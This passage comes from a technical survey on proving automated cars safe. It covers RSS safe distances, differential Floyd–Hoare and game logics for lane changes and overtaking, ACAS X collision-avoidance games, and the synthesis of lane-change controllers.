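
before it stops drifting, so the sides of the two cars must be at least

μ + D(u₁) + D(u₂)

apart. The margin μ is needed because no car holds its sideways position exactly. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 seconds, a_s is 0.5 and b_s is 1 metre per second squared, and μ is 10 centimetres. Two cars that keep to their lanes then need 0.29 metres between them. If one moves over at 1 metre per second, they need 1.54 metres. Cars 2 metres wide in the middle of 3.5-metre lanes are only 1.5 metres apart, so the sideways distance is too short almost as soon as a lane change begins.

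Two cars are in danger only while both the lengthways and the sideways distance are too short. Whichever distance became too short last determines what each car must do. For example, an ego car at 100 km/h that moves in front of a car doing 130 km/h needs a gap of 126.2 metres, by the earlier figures, if the car behind may take half a second to react. If the gap is only 60 metres, the lengthways distance is already too short when the lane change begins, so the sideways distance becomes too short last. The ego car must then stop moving sideways, and the other car only has to avoid drifting towards it.

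If the gap starts at 140 metres, the sideways distance becomes unsafe first. The lengthways distance becomes unsafe when the gap has shrunk to 126.2 metres, and then the car behind must brake. In the two-car program, the overtaken driver had to brake whenever the gap was too short, but under RSS the driver must do so only if the ego car left enough room when it moved in.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by hand that no cars collide on a road with parallel lanes if all of them respond in this way. The proof takes each pair of cars separately and shows that every dangerous period ends without a crash. Pairs can be treated separately because a car's duties towards different cars never conflict. RSS never requires a car to accelerate for a car behind it, so a car can compute the limit that each neighbour imposes and obey the strictest. The verified highway controller had no such guarantee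 for a car astride two lanes.

### Safe in the wrong lane

In Hasuo's pull-over scenario, the ego car drives in lane 1 and must stop at a point y_tgt on the hard shoulder (lane 3). In lane 2, car 1 is almost level with the ego car and car 2 is further ahead. Car 3 is ahead of the ego car in lane 1.

Under plain RSS the ego car is safe, but it may drive past its stopping place. While car 1 is alongside, the sideways rule blocks every attempt to move over. If the two cars drive at similar speeds, this can continue until they have passed the stopping place. No rule makes the ego car slow down early, because nothing dangerous is happening. The first motorway controller built on reserved road space had a similar fault, since cars could keep withdrawing their claims forever.

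A rule that guarantees arrival on the hard shoulder has to determine whether to pull in ahead of car 1 or behind it, how long to accelerate or brake, and whether enough road remains afterwards. The number of cases makes such a rule hard to derive by hand, so Hasuo and his co-authors developed differential Floyd–Hoare logic (dFHL) to divide the problem into stages.

### Statements with four parts

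Floyd–Hoare logic is a classic method for proving programs correct. Its basic statement, {A} α {B}, is true if B holds after program α whenever A held before it. A statement in dFHL has a fourth part:

{A} α {B} : S.

If A holds when α starts, then α terminates, B holds at the end, and S holds throughout. For a driving rule, A is the condition, α the proper response, B the goal and S the requirement to keep safe distances.

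The fourth part is necessary because motion in dL may stop at any time, while motion in dFHL, written dwhile (C) {x′ = f}, follows the equation and stops only when C becomes false. The end state therefore gives no information about the states along the way. A single dFHL statement covers both arrival and safety, whereas dL would use a diamond for arrival and a box for safety. Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, describes dFHL as theoretically close to dL but simplified for the people who write the proofs.

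Its most useful rule here joins two stages. From

{A} α {B} : S and {B} β {C} : S

one may conclude {A} α; β {C} : S. The goal of one stage has to be the starting condition of the next, so it pays to begin with the last stage.

### Working backwards from the stopping place

Hasuo divides the pull-over into four stages, in two versions.

| Stage | Pulling in ahead of car 1 | Pulling in behind car 1 |
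|---|---|---|
| Prepare in lane 1 | make room from cars 1 and 2, match car 2's speed | make room from car 1, slow to the lowest permitted speed |
| Move to lane 2 | stay between cars 1 and 2, clear of car 3 | stay behind car 1, clear of car 3 |
| Move to the shoulder | keep clear of car 2 | keep clear of car 1 |
| Stop | come to rest at y_tgt | come to rest at y_tgt |

The last stage shows how a rule arises. With y for the ego car's position, v for its speed and b for its braking rate, a simple response is to cruise and then brake:

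```
dwhile (y + v²/(2b) < y_tgt) { y′ = v, v′ = 0 };
dwhile (v > 0) { y′ = v, v′ = −b }
```

While the car cruises, its stopping point y + v²/(2b) advances at rate v. If v is positive, the stopping point reaches y_tgt, and the first loop ends exactly there. While the car brakes, the stopping point stays where it is, as in the proof for the stop line, and v falls at rate b until it reaches zero. The car is then at y_tgt. The dFHL rule for dwhile requires this kind of argument, with one quantity that keeps its sign and another that runs down so that the loop must end. There are no other cars on the shoulder, so safety is immediate. The starting condition for this stage is therefore

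v > 0 and y + v²/(2b) ≤ y_tgt.

That condition becomes the goal of the stage before. If a move to the shoulder takes τ seconds at constant speed, the car covers vτ during it, so it has to begin with

y + vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ y_tgt.

It also needs the RSS distance to car 1. The ego car has slowed to the lowest permitted speed, so it is no faster than car 1, and a gap that is long enough at the start stays long enough. The move into lane 2 adds another vτ in the same way.

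An example shows what the first stage contributes. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 14 metres per second and the other cars at 10, and car 1's rear bumper is 2 metres behind the ego car's front bumper. The lowest permitted speed is 8 metres per second, and each lane change takes 3 seconds. The RSS parameters are the example values in Hasuo's 2022 introduction, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s².

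The ego car brakes to 8 metres per second in 1.5 seconds, over 16.5 metres. Car 1's rear bumper is then 3.5 metres behind the ego car's front, and it has to be 5.5 metres ahead. At a speed difference of 2 metres per second, this takes another 4.5 seconds, in which the ego car travels 36 metres. The two lane changes take 48 metres and the final stop takes 8. The ego car can therefore yield to car 1 and still reach the stopping place if it is at least 108.4 metres away.

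The same procedure gives a starting condition for every other way of carrying out the first stage. The final rule requires at least one of the starting conditions to hold, and its proper response is to carry out the corresponding plan. Once none of them holds, the ego car is no longer guaranteed to reach the shoulder, so it has to begin one of the plans before then.

*A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (National Institute of Informatics, 2022) reports that the workflow makes it possible to derive a rule for a complex scenario in a few weeks, and that the rule then applies to any make of car. Hasuo's group checks each logical step with software, but not with a prover that has a small trusted core, as KeYmaera X does. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the method to intersections.

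### Ahead, behind or not at all

In 2023 Hasuo showed simulations of two situations, each with three controllers: an ordinary planner, the same planner with plain RSS as a safeguard, and the same planner with the goal-aware rule as a safeguard.

| Controller | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | cuts in dangerously | arrives safely but slowly |
| Planner with plain RSS | safe, never reaches the shoulder | arrives safely but slowly |
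| Planner with goal-aware rule | brakes, pulls in behind, arrives | accelerates, pulls in ahead, arrives |

The second situation is more surprising because the safeguard made the car drive more assertively. A planner that looks only a short way ahead gains nothing by speeding up to pass. The goal-aware rule contains a complete plan proved to end safely on the shoulder, so the car can commit to it.

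### When the other cars change speed

The proof of the goal-aware rule assumes that cars 1, 2 and 3 keep their speeds constant, whereas the lead driver in the two-car program may do anything that the engine and brakes allow. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues add a second safeguard for cases where this assumption fails. An ordinary planner drives as long as the goal-aware condition holds with some margin. When the margin runs out, the goal-aware response takes over. If another car then changes speed, plain RSS takes over and brakes.

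Proving such a switch safe requires a way to describe a program that stops halfway. Eberhart and colleagues add the construct "α as long as C", which runs α and breaks off the instant C becomes false. They also split the fourth part of a dFHL statement in two, separating what the proof assumes about the surroundings from what the car guarantees. This gives them two theorems about the same pair of safeguards:

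- If the other cars hold their speeds, the ego car keeps its RSS distances and stops at the target.
- If they don't, the ego car still keeps its RSS distance to every car ahead, but it may not arrive.

In the second theorem, plain RSS is safe only if its own condition holds when it takes over from the goal-aware response. The condition holds then because the goal-aware response has kept the RSS distances up to that point, both in the current lane and in any lane the car is about to enter. Eberhart and colleagues prove this step by reasoning directly about the possible runs, without using the rules of their logic.

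The second theorem also assumes that any car behind the ego car in the same lane keeps its own RSS distance throughout. If the ego car cuts in too closely, the run breaks this assumption and the theorem doesn't cover it, much as the faulty two-car program left out some runs. The goal-aware plan instead protects against reckless cut-ins by having the ego car make room from car 1 before moving over.

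If the more ambitious controllers can take over again, the system might switch back and forth forever and never finish. Eberhart and colleagues describe two remedies, limiting the number of switches and using timers. They also hand control back only when the distances exceed the RSS minimum by a larger margin than the one that triggered the switch. They prove that with all three layers together, the car keeps its safe distances, and that if the other cars hold their speeds, any run that ends does so at the target.

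They tested the system in simulation with a research prototype of a planner from Mazda, varying the stopping place, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when other cars braked. No collisions occurred, and the ego car reached the shoulder whenever the other cars didn't brake. The paper describes two runs in detail but doesn't give the total number. Both start from the positions and speeds in the example above, with car 2's rear bumper 30 metres ahead of the ego car's front and car 3's 90 metres ahead.

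In one case, the stopping place was 180 metres away. The ego car began to accelerate to pull in ahead of car 1, but car 2 braked at 3 metres per second squared for half a second, so plain RSS took over and held the ego car in lane 1. Once car 2 stopped braking, the original plan was possible again, so the ego car passed car 1 and reached the shoulder.

In the other case, the stopping place was 120 metres away and car 2 braked for two seconds, which would slow it from 10 to 4 metres per second. Passing was no longer safe, so the ego car followed the goal-aware rule's other plan, braking, pulling in behind car 1 and stopping on the shoulder.

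### From a proved rule to running code

Strauss and Mitsch derive executable code from the proved RSS rule, rather than using RSS as a safeguard around an unproved planner. Their dL model lets both cars choose any acceleration within their limits while the distance is safe, and requires the proper response otherwise. At the boundary, either is allowed.

Besides the theorems for following, Strauss and Mitsch proved in KeYmaera X that RSS is safe for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, and that its required distance is the shortest safe one. Both cars must brake, so this distance is the sum of what each needs to stop. It is 235 metres for two cars at 100 km/h with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking of 4 metres per second squared. An overtaking car on a country road needed 1,390 metres of free road because it had to finish the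 manoeuvre, whereas this rule only requires the two cars to stop before they collide. The original RSS expects the car on the wrong side to brake harder than the one in its own lane, but Strauss and Mitsch's printed formulas use the same braking rate for both.

A computer can't execute "choose any acceleration", so somebody has to replace each open choice with a definite one. There are four kinds of choice in the model:

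- whether to drive freely or respond when the distance is exactly the minimum
- which acceleration to pick
- how long to move before the next decision
- how often to repeat the loop

Strauss and Mitsch give an example that fixes the acceleration in free driving, so that the rear car always accelerates fully and the front car always brakes fully. They prove that this version refines the original, so the safety theorem carries over, as it did for the highway network's controller.

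The hybrid program is then translated into Python. Strauss and Mitsch prove by hand, construct by construct, that the hybrid program can reach every state the Python program reaches. The proof assumes exact real arithmetic. To deal with rounding, they suggest interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower bounds on each value. If the Python version of a model that has not yet been proved safe produces a collision, that collision is also a counterexample to the model.

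Strauss and Mitsch demonstrate this kind of testing on a follower whose faulty controller always accelerates as hard as its own checks allow. A ModelPlex monitor, like the one for the highway network, checks each decision. In the simulation, the controller keeps accelerating for one time step after the distance has become unsafe. The monitor raises an alarm at that step, and the car later runs into the one ahead. The car would have avoided the collision if it had begun the proper response at the alarm. A crash without an earlier alarm would point to a fault in the model. They chose this test by hand to hit the boundary case and leave an automatic search for subtler faults to future work.

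The paper's formulas also contain misprints. The distance formula lacks the square of the reaction time in one term, which would make the distance too short for reaction times above one second. The line for the front car's response lacks a minus sign, so it would require the car to accelerate instead of only limiting how hard it brakes. The explanation of the proof describes the intended rule.

### Caution and brake limits

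Critics of RSS usually object that its distances are too long for real traffic. Strauss and Mitsch's theorem about shorter distances answers part of this objection by showing that none of the required gap is superfluous under the assumptions. The numbers in the formula, above all the braking rates, are still open to dispute. The table gives the gap for two cars at 100 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

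| Car behind is sure of braking at | Car ahead may brake at | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 44.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60.9 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 70.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | any rate | 109.1 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 27.3 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the choice of limits trades safety against usefulness. A follower can't know how hard the car ahead can brake, and if that car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer applies and there may be a crash. But if the follower allowed for any braking rate, it would have to treat every moving car as though it were standing still, which would bring normal traffic to a halt. They propose that regulators set the limits, with different values for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads.

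Hasuo adds several ways to make the rules less restrictive. Regulators could adapt the assumptions to motorways, towns or particular countries. The rules could account for what drivers know about each other, since others should react differently to a car that is signalling. Allowing more responses would also help, because a car that may swerve as well as brake has to meet a much weaker condition. The RSS+ extension adjusts the balance between safety and progress before a situation becomes critical. Hasuo also points out that when RSS is used as a safeguard, the car's ordinary planner stays in control most of the time, so passengers should seldom feel the harsher response.

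Better brakes on the ego car would also shorten the required gap, as the last row shows, but the formula is valid only if the car behind is assumed to brake less hard than the car ahead can. Suppose an automated car travelling at 30 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared and follows a lorry travelling at 20 that can brake at only 5. With no reaction time, the formula requires a gap of 16.25 metres, the difference between their stopping distances. But after 3.3 seconds of full braking, both would still be moving at 3.3 metres per second and the car would have closed 16.7 metres, which is more than the gap, so it would already have hit the lorry.

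## Treating the other driver as a player, with proofs in game logics

In the proofs so far, a designer specifies what the ego car does, and the proof shows that this is safe against everything the other cars may do. If the proof fails, the designer doesn't learn whether a safe response exists. When the ego car is in the oncoming lane and the driver beside it speeds up, the designer needs to know whether the ego car can stay safe whatever the other driver does.

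### What dL cannot say

dL has no direct way to state this. A box covers every run of the program, so it treats the two drivers' choices alike. A diamond is true if at least one run ends well, and that run may be one in which the overtaken driver politely slows down.

Nesting the two operators gives the formula [lead]⟨ego⟩safe, which is true if, for every choice the lead driver makes, the ego car has at least one choice that ends safely. This describes a game with one round, and a second round needs the longer formula [lead]⟨ego⟩(safe ∧ [lead]⟨ego⟩safe). As Quesel and Platzer point out in *Playing Hybrid Games with KeYmaera* (2012), this works for any fixed number of rounds, but one usually wants safety however many rounds there are. With a decision every half second, the 25-second overtake on the country road would need 50 nested pairs, and the formula would not cover the rest of the drive.

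Quesel and Platzer therefore added loops over whole games to dL. One player announces at the start how many rounds to play. They used the extended logic in KeYmaera to prove that a robot can meet a combined safety and progress goal in a factory whose other machines may interfere with it.

### Angel, Demon and the order of moves

*Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) adds a single operator to hybrid programs to build differential game logic (dGL), the game logic in use today. Each choice in the program belongs to one of two players, called Angel and Demon. Angel makes all choices by default: which branch to take, which value to assign, how long the cars move and how often a loop repeats. The dual operator, written αᵈ, swaps the players' roles inside α. In the game a_e := *; (a_l := *)ᵈ, Angel picks the ego car's acceleration, and then Demon picks the lead car's.

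The formula ⟨α⟩P is true in a state if Angel has a *winning strategy* there, meaning a way of making her choices so that P holds at the end whatever Demon does. The formula [α]P is true if Demon has a winning strategy for making P hold. In a game without duals, Demon makes no choices, so [α]P means that P holds whatever Angel does, as in dL.

The proof rules turn each choice into a quantifier. The short game above becomes "there is an a_e such that for all a_l …", and reversing the order of moves gives "for all a_l there is an a_e …". Players in dGL move in turn and see everything that has happened so far, so the logic does not model simultaneous moves directly.

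Platzer proved that these games are *determined*, meaning that in every state exactly one player has a winning strategy. So if the ego car can't force a safe outcome, the other side can force an unsafe one. He also proved that dGL can express properties that no dL formula can.

In dL, a failed test discards the run, so any safety claim about a model with no runs left can be proved. In dGL, a player who fails a test or has no permitted move loses at once. For example, Prebet and Platzer's program ?(x = 0); x := 1 blocks on its second round. If Demon decides how often it repeats, he asks for a second round and Angel loses. A controller that runs out of permitted actions therefore cannot be proved safe.

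This protection covers only the player whose strategy the theorem is about. In the two-car program, an overly strict test left the overtaken driver with no options when a reckless ego car cut in. If Demon plays that driver, he loses because he has no legal move, and the reckless ego car still wins. The modeller still has to check that the opponent's rules allow what real drivers do.

### An overtaking game

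The following illustrative game is small enough to solve by hand. An ego car is in the oncoming lane of a country road, level with the car it meant to overtake. The other driver has sped up, so both cars are doing 100 km/h, and an oncoming car is approaching at top speed V. Angel plays the ego car, and Demon plays the driver being overtaken.

```
( a_e := *; ?(−B ≤ a_e ≤ A);
  ( a_l := *; ?(−b ≤ a_l ≤ A) )ᵈ;
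  t := 0;
  { x_e′ = v_e, v_e′ = a_e, x_l′ = v_l, v_l′ = a_l,
    x_o′ = −V, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T } )*
```

The oncoming car's position is x_o. The overtaken car can accelerate as hard as the ego car, but its driver brakes at no more than b, which may be less than B. Angel also decides when each round ends, after at most T seconds, and when the game stops. This doesn't help her, because her best play is the same in every round. The program has no lower limit on speed because the manoeuvre ends before either car could stop.

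The ego car wins if it reaches a state in which

x_e + L ≤ x_l **and** v_e ≤ v_l **and** x_e + L + 2(v_e + V) ≤ x_o.

The overtaking car is then behind the overtaken car and no faster, and it has two seconds to move over before the oncoming car arrives. From there it can always stay behind by braking, if B is at least b.

The ego car can't win by accelerating, since the other driver can accelerate just as hard. A driver who does so blocks the way forward but opens the way back. The ego car's best strategy is therefore to brake fully, which makes every part of the winning condition easier to reach. The driver's best counter is to brake as hard as the rules allow, to stay alongside. The ego car then falls back at the relative acceleration B − b, and from a level position it is behind after

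t₁ = √(2L/(B − b))

seconds. The free road it needs in front of its bumper, up to the oncoming car, is (v + V)t₁ − Bt₁²/2 + 2(v + V − Bt₁), where v is its speed at the start. The table uses cars 4.5 metres long, an oncoming car at 100 km/h and B = 6 metres per second squared.

| Overtaken driver brakes at no more than | Time to get behind, from level | Free road needed, from level | Free road needed if the ego car is 4 m further ahead |
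|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (may only accelerate) | 1.2 s | 160 m | 176 m |
| 2 m/s² | 1.5 s | 170 m | 188 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2.1 s | 190 m | 213 m |
| 5 m/s² | 3.0 s | 215 m | 240 m |
| 6 m/s² | never | no distance is enough | no distance is enough |

These distances are far shorter than the 1,390 metres that the country-road protocol requires before a car pulls out, because that protocol does not let the car abandon the overtake and drop back. They apply only to a car that is already alongside the one it is overtaking, and they do not account for any car that has closed up behind the overtaken one.

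In the last row, the overtaken driver can copy every acceleration the ego car chooses, as in Yuan and colleagues' example, so the ego car never gets clear.

Copying works only because the overtaken driver moves second. If he had to choose first in each half-second round, with A = 2, the ego car could always pick an acceleration that differs from his by at least 4, whatever he chose between −6 and 2. After one round their speeds would differ by at least 2 metres per second, and he couldn't cancel that difference later. With enough free road, the ego car would get clear in front or behind within about two and a half seconds. A real driver needs time to notice and react, so letting him move second is a cautious assumption.

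### Published games about driving

Nobody seems to have published a dGL proof of a complete overtaking manoeuvre or a lane change. Platzer suggests treating the Carnegie Mellon car-following exercise as a game in his course notes, *Hybrid Systems & Games*, and the nearest published game is also about car following. In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) model two cars in one lane. The lead driver first picks any acceleration between −B and A, the follower then picks its own, and Demon decides how long the motion lasts, up to T. Their software computed the states from which the follower can avoid a collision for ever. In those states, the follower is behind the lead car and no faster.

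The follower can win from these states by copying the leader, which here works in the ego car's favour. But the condition is much stricter than the safe distance. A car at 100 km/h behind one at 80 loses at any gap, although in the two-car program a gap of 23.1 metres was enough if it braked at once. This is because braking cars can roll backwards for ever in the model, as in Platzer's first example for a lane with many cars. With a gap of one kilometre, the cars would crash after three minutes, when both would be reversing at over 1,000 metres per second.

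A dGL proof establishes that a winning strategy exists, but engineers building a car also want the strategy itself. In *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bohrer and Platzer (2021) present Kaisar, a proof language for a constructive version of dGL in which each proof contains the strategy as a program. They used it to redo and extend earlier proofs about driving in one and two dimensions. The opponent in their games can disturb the controller's timing and the vehicle's motion.

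In one of their examples, a vehicle must stop close to a goal without passing it. The vehicle picks a speed for each round without knowing how long the round will last, and the opponent may end it at any time between T/2 and T. The vehicle wins by choosing the remaining distance divided by T as its speed. It then never overshoots and covers at least half of the remaining distance in each round, so 100 metres shrink to at most 50 and then to at most 25. The lower limit T/2 is needed only for progress, because without it the opponent could end every round immediately and the vehicle would never move. For the same reason, a game about completing an overtake needs a similar limit if the opponent controls the time.

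Most other games that researchers have proved are small or lie outside road traffic. *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving* (Mitsch, 2025), a report on an annual comparison of provers, describes its game benchmarks as small-scale examples. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) proved five case studies with the help of a language model. These include a train and a nuclear coolant system, but no cars.

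### Aircraft whose pilots decide independently

The largest comparable proofs are about aircraft. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes too close. For example, it may tell the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It aims to prevent the two aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Enough distance in either dimension is therefore safe, as it is for two cars side by side.

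Earlier dL proofs about ACAS X assumed that the intruder flies straight on at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, made the intruder's pilot a player. In each round of their basic game:

1. The system picks an instruction that satisfies a "safe region" condition on the aircraft's relative positions and speeds.
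2. The pilot of the protected aircraft picks any vertical acceleration within its limits.
3. The intruder's pilot picks an acceleration of at most c.
4. Both aircraft fly on until the next decision.

The protected pilot has to choose before knowing the intruder's choice, like the ego car in the overtaking game. The limit c has the same role as b, the overtaken driver's hardest braking. Cleaveland and colleagues assume that the protected aircraft can overcome the worst manoeuvre within this limit, because no strategy lets a pilot escape an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

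An intruder that manoeuvres delays separation even when the limit on its acceleration is lower. The aviation authority assumes that a pilot following a first instruction accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more. An aircraft that does this from level flight until it is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, then holds that rate, gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the intruder accelerates upwards at half that acceleration, gaining 100 feet on it takes seven seconds, and the protected aircraft must keep accelerating until it is climbing at more than twice the instructed rate.

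The proofs come in three classes. Each begins with an intruder that cannot manoeuvre, then adds freedom.

| Class | What the protected aircraft does | What the intruder may change |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite time | follows one instruction for ever | nothing, then its vertical speed, then its horizontal direction |
| Bounded time | follows one instruction for a limited time | nothing, then its vertical speed |
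| "Safeable" | follows one instruction for a limited time, then another for ever | nothing, then its vertical speed |

In each class, Cleaveland and colleagues give a formula for the safe region and prove in KeYmaera X that the protected pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision from within that region. The formulas keep quantities such as the acceleration limits symbolic, so they still apply if a new version of ACAS X changes the numbers. The pilot's response can also depend on what the intruder does, and can be milder if the intruder happens to help.

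The theorems can be used to judge ACAS X, since any instruction that keeps the aircraft inside the safe region is safe. They do not cover ACAS X itself, whose core is a lookup table with over 29 million regions, which would give at least half a trillion cases to check.

An overtaking proof would most resemble the third class. The ego car may keep passing for another round even if its present course would end in a collision, provided it can still win by dropping back afterwards. The overtaking game above gives the states in which dropping back works. The aircraft proofs have only one other player and no lanes, but an overtaking car must also deal with oncoming traffic and with whoever is following the car it passes.

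### Opponents who do not want to crash

Intruder pilots don't try to cause collisions, and few overtaken drivers would brake hard to keep someone in the path of an oncoming car. Platzer uses the term *analytic competition* for proofs that treat the other side as an opponent only because its intentions are unknown. Such a proof holds whatever the other driver wants, but it rules out many manoeuvres that would be safe in practice. In the overtaking game, allowing for a driver who may brake at 5 metres per second squared to block the ego car raises the free road needed from 160 to 215 metres.

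*Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic* (Butte and Platzer, 2025) gives each player their own goal. Its formula ⟨α⟩(P, Q) is true if Angel can achieve P in the game α while both players know that Demon wants Q. The goals may overlap, so both can win or both can lose.

In the new logic, no player loses on purpose, and a player with several winning options picks one that also lets the other player win. A player who has already lost has no reason to help, so an unfriendly move early in a game can later hurt the player who made it. For example, suppose Demon sets x to 0 or 1, and Angel wants x = 1. In dGL, Demon picks 0 to stop her from winning. In the new logic, he picks 1 if his own goal is met either way.

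Suppose the overtaken driver's goal is only to avoid a collision involving his own car. He can achieve that by staying level or by accelerating while the ego car brakes. Under these rules he accelerates, and with A = 2 the ego car is behind him after 1.1 seconds and needs 154 metres of free road. The ego car now wins even if he can brake as hard as it can, which was impossible in the hostile game. But the theorem depends on having his goal right, so it does not apply if he would rather punish the ego car's driver.

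Butte and Platzer warn that two players who both want to avoid a crash may still crash if each relies on the other to prevent it. For example, if the two drivers on the country road both brake at 6 metres per second squared to let the other go first, the cars stay level and the ego car stays in the oncoming lane. The same happens if both accelerate.

The logic avoids this confusion because the game specifies which player makes each choice and in what order. A player can count on help only in the other player's moves. The player who moves second can see the first player's move, so if the ego car brakes, the overtaken driver can respond by accelerating. Drivers on a road choose at the same time, so anyone applying the logic to traffic has to justify the order, for instance by a signal or a right-of-way rule.

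Butte and Platzer give proof rules for the logic and show that its games can be translated back into dGL, though the translation repeats formulas and duplicates proof work. Their example has two planes on the ground. Angel has tomato juice and needs exactly 3 litres of orange juice, while Demon has orange juice and needs exactly 5 litres of tomato juice. Angel fills Demon's tank first, and then Demon fills hers. If she stopped at 4 litres, Demon would already have lost and would have no reason to give her the right amount. They leave collision avoidance in the air to a full case study.

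### Three players and their coalitions

Overtaking on a country road involves three drivers, and any two of them may work together. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) extends the approach to this case. Each player has a goal, and the members of a coalition try to achieve all of their goals at once, while players outside it may act against them. A formula can express that some coalition from a given list can win, or that every coalition on the list can.

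The country-road example shows the difference when the overtaken car can brake as hard as the ego car. On its own, the ego car can't win at any distance. Together with the overtaken driver, it needs 154 metres to get back into its lane, even if the oncoming driver does nothing to help. Together with the oncoming driver, it can't get back, because the overtaken driver may still copy its every move. But the ego and oncoming cars can each brake to a standstill in 64.3 metres, so they avoid a crash if they start at least 129 metres apart.

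Butte's own example is also small. A car driver and a motorcyclist each need 5 litres of petrol from a filling station that has only 5 left. The driver and the attendant can win as a coalition, but not every coalition that includes the driver can. If the driver has no partner, the attendant may sell to the motorcyclist, and all three together can't win because there is only enough petrol for one vehicle.

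Every three-player formula has an equivalent in the two-player logic. Butte calls this surprising at first, since coalitions only become interesting with a third player. In principle, then, three-player traffic games need no new kind of proof, but no traffic case study has used the logic yet.

### Simultaneous moves and comparing strategies

Work on reserved road space has led to a different kind of game. Hamarneh's *Formal Verification of Strategies for Autonomous Driving*, a research plan for the iFM 2023 doctoral symposium, starts from the urban version of MLSL. Cars take discrete steps such as accelerating, signalling or changing lane. They all choose at the same time, so no driver can see and copy another's choice within the same step. The model has no differential equations, so stopping distances would have to come from elsewhere.

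Hamarneh writes properties in *strategy logic*, where formulas can refer to strategies by name. For example, one can state that the ego car has a strategy x that prevents collisions whatever strategy y the other cars follow. Since x and y are variables, one can also compare two strategies for the same car, which dGL does not directly support.

Hamarneh's plan is mainly meant for comparing strategies, with energy use as the standard example. One method averages a strategy's energy use over what the other cars might do in each traffic situation, then adds the results for all situations. The other follows a car along its whole route, because a detour by motorway may look wasteful at each step but still be quicker overall. Safety is one of the properties Hamarneh intends to express, but the plan contains no safety proof.

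The model is planned in three stages. In the first, there are finitely many cars, and every driver knows the whole map and everyone's destination. The second gives drivers profiles, such as aggressive or confident, that help others predict their moves, and lets drivers choose at random. In the third, cars come and go, and each driver knows only the road network, their own destination and the traffic in view. dGL assumes that both players see everything, so it does not directly cover the third stage, which includes the normal situation of a driver whose view is blocked by a lorry ahead.

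## Letting software find the controller and the proof

A person had to find the table of permitted choices for the two-car program and the matching invariant. Game logics don't remove this work, because someone must still supply the strategy to prove that the ego car can win. KeYmaera X can do some of it automatically. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that, given only the formula, it proved 50 of 61 small hybrid systems and 5 of 8 larger case studies on trains, aircraft and robots. With hand-written scripts, it proved all eight case studies. Researchers have tried to automate the rest, starting with the rules for when a car may change lanes.

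### Deriving the lane-change protocol

Hilscher and colleagues designed their motorway controller by hand and then proved it safe. *Synthesizing and Verifying Controllers for Multi-Lane Traffic Maneuvers* (Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues, 2017) instead calculates a controller from a description of what cars can do and what must never happen. It models traffic as a finite set of situations with steps between them. The ego car's controller can prevent its own steps but not those of other cars, so calculating the controller means solving a game against the surrounding traffic.

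Situations in which two reservations overlap are forbidden. An algorithm deletes them, then deletes every situation from which another car's step leads to a deleted one, and every situation with no possible next step. It repeats this until there are no more situations to delete. The remaining situations form the most permissive safe controller, and if none remain, no safe controller exists.

Cars make no claims in their first protocol. A car reserves the new lane, moves over and gives up the old one. Two cars on either side of an empty lane can then be in four joint situations, and the one where both have reserved the middle lane is forbidden if their reservations would overlap. If the cars act one at a time, the algorithm leaves a single condition, that a car may reserve a lane only if no other car has reserved an overlapping stretch.

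If the cars can act at the same instant, this protocol has no safe controller. Both cars may find the lane empty and reserve it together, and neither can stop the other, so the only remedy is to forbid reservations. Adding the claim solves the problem, and the algorithm then produces the 2011 controller's check against both claims and reservations. The original proof justified that check only for cars that act in turn. The check works only if each car holds its claim long enough for all the others to see it.

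A similar coincidence can occur with a car already in the new lane, if its braking distance reaches the claim just as the claim becomes a reservation. Bochmann and colleagues therefore add a margin to the stretch that the ego car checks. If the ego car is doing 100 km/h, the car behind is doing 130 km/h, and reading another car's reservation takes half a second, the margin has to be 4.2 metres at constant speeds. It rises to 13.6 metres if the car behind is accelerating at 2 m/s² and can count on braking at 4 m/s².

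Cars that cannot sense each other's braking distances need to exchange messages, and software can derive those too. The designer adds a step to the protocol that reads the braking distance of the car behind, and assigns the step to that car. A second algorithm then splits the protocol into a program for each car and inserts a request and a reply. The helper only sends its braking distance and the ego car decides whether it can move over, whereas in the 2011 version the helper made that decision.

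The method finds the order of steps and the conditions on them, but separate controllers still have to handle speed and steering. It also assumes that a controller observes every relevant step of the other cars. If a controller observes only some of them, the number of situations can grow exponentially, and no algorithm can solve the general problem of finding separate controllers for separate cars. The result also doesn't guarantee that a car ever changes lanes. For instance, a car never uses a gap that travels at its own speed slightly ahead of it, because the protocol doesn't let it speed up to reach the gap.

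### Computing the permitted actions

Control-envelope synthesis also finds the distances. *CESAR* takes a hybrid program with its tests left blank and calculates formulas to fill them in. In 2025 Kabra and colleagues extended this to hybrid games, including the car-following game described earlier.

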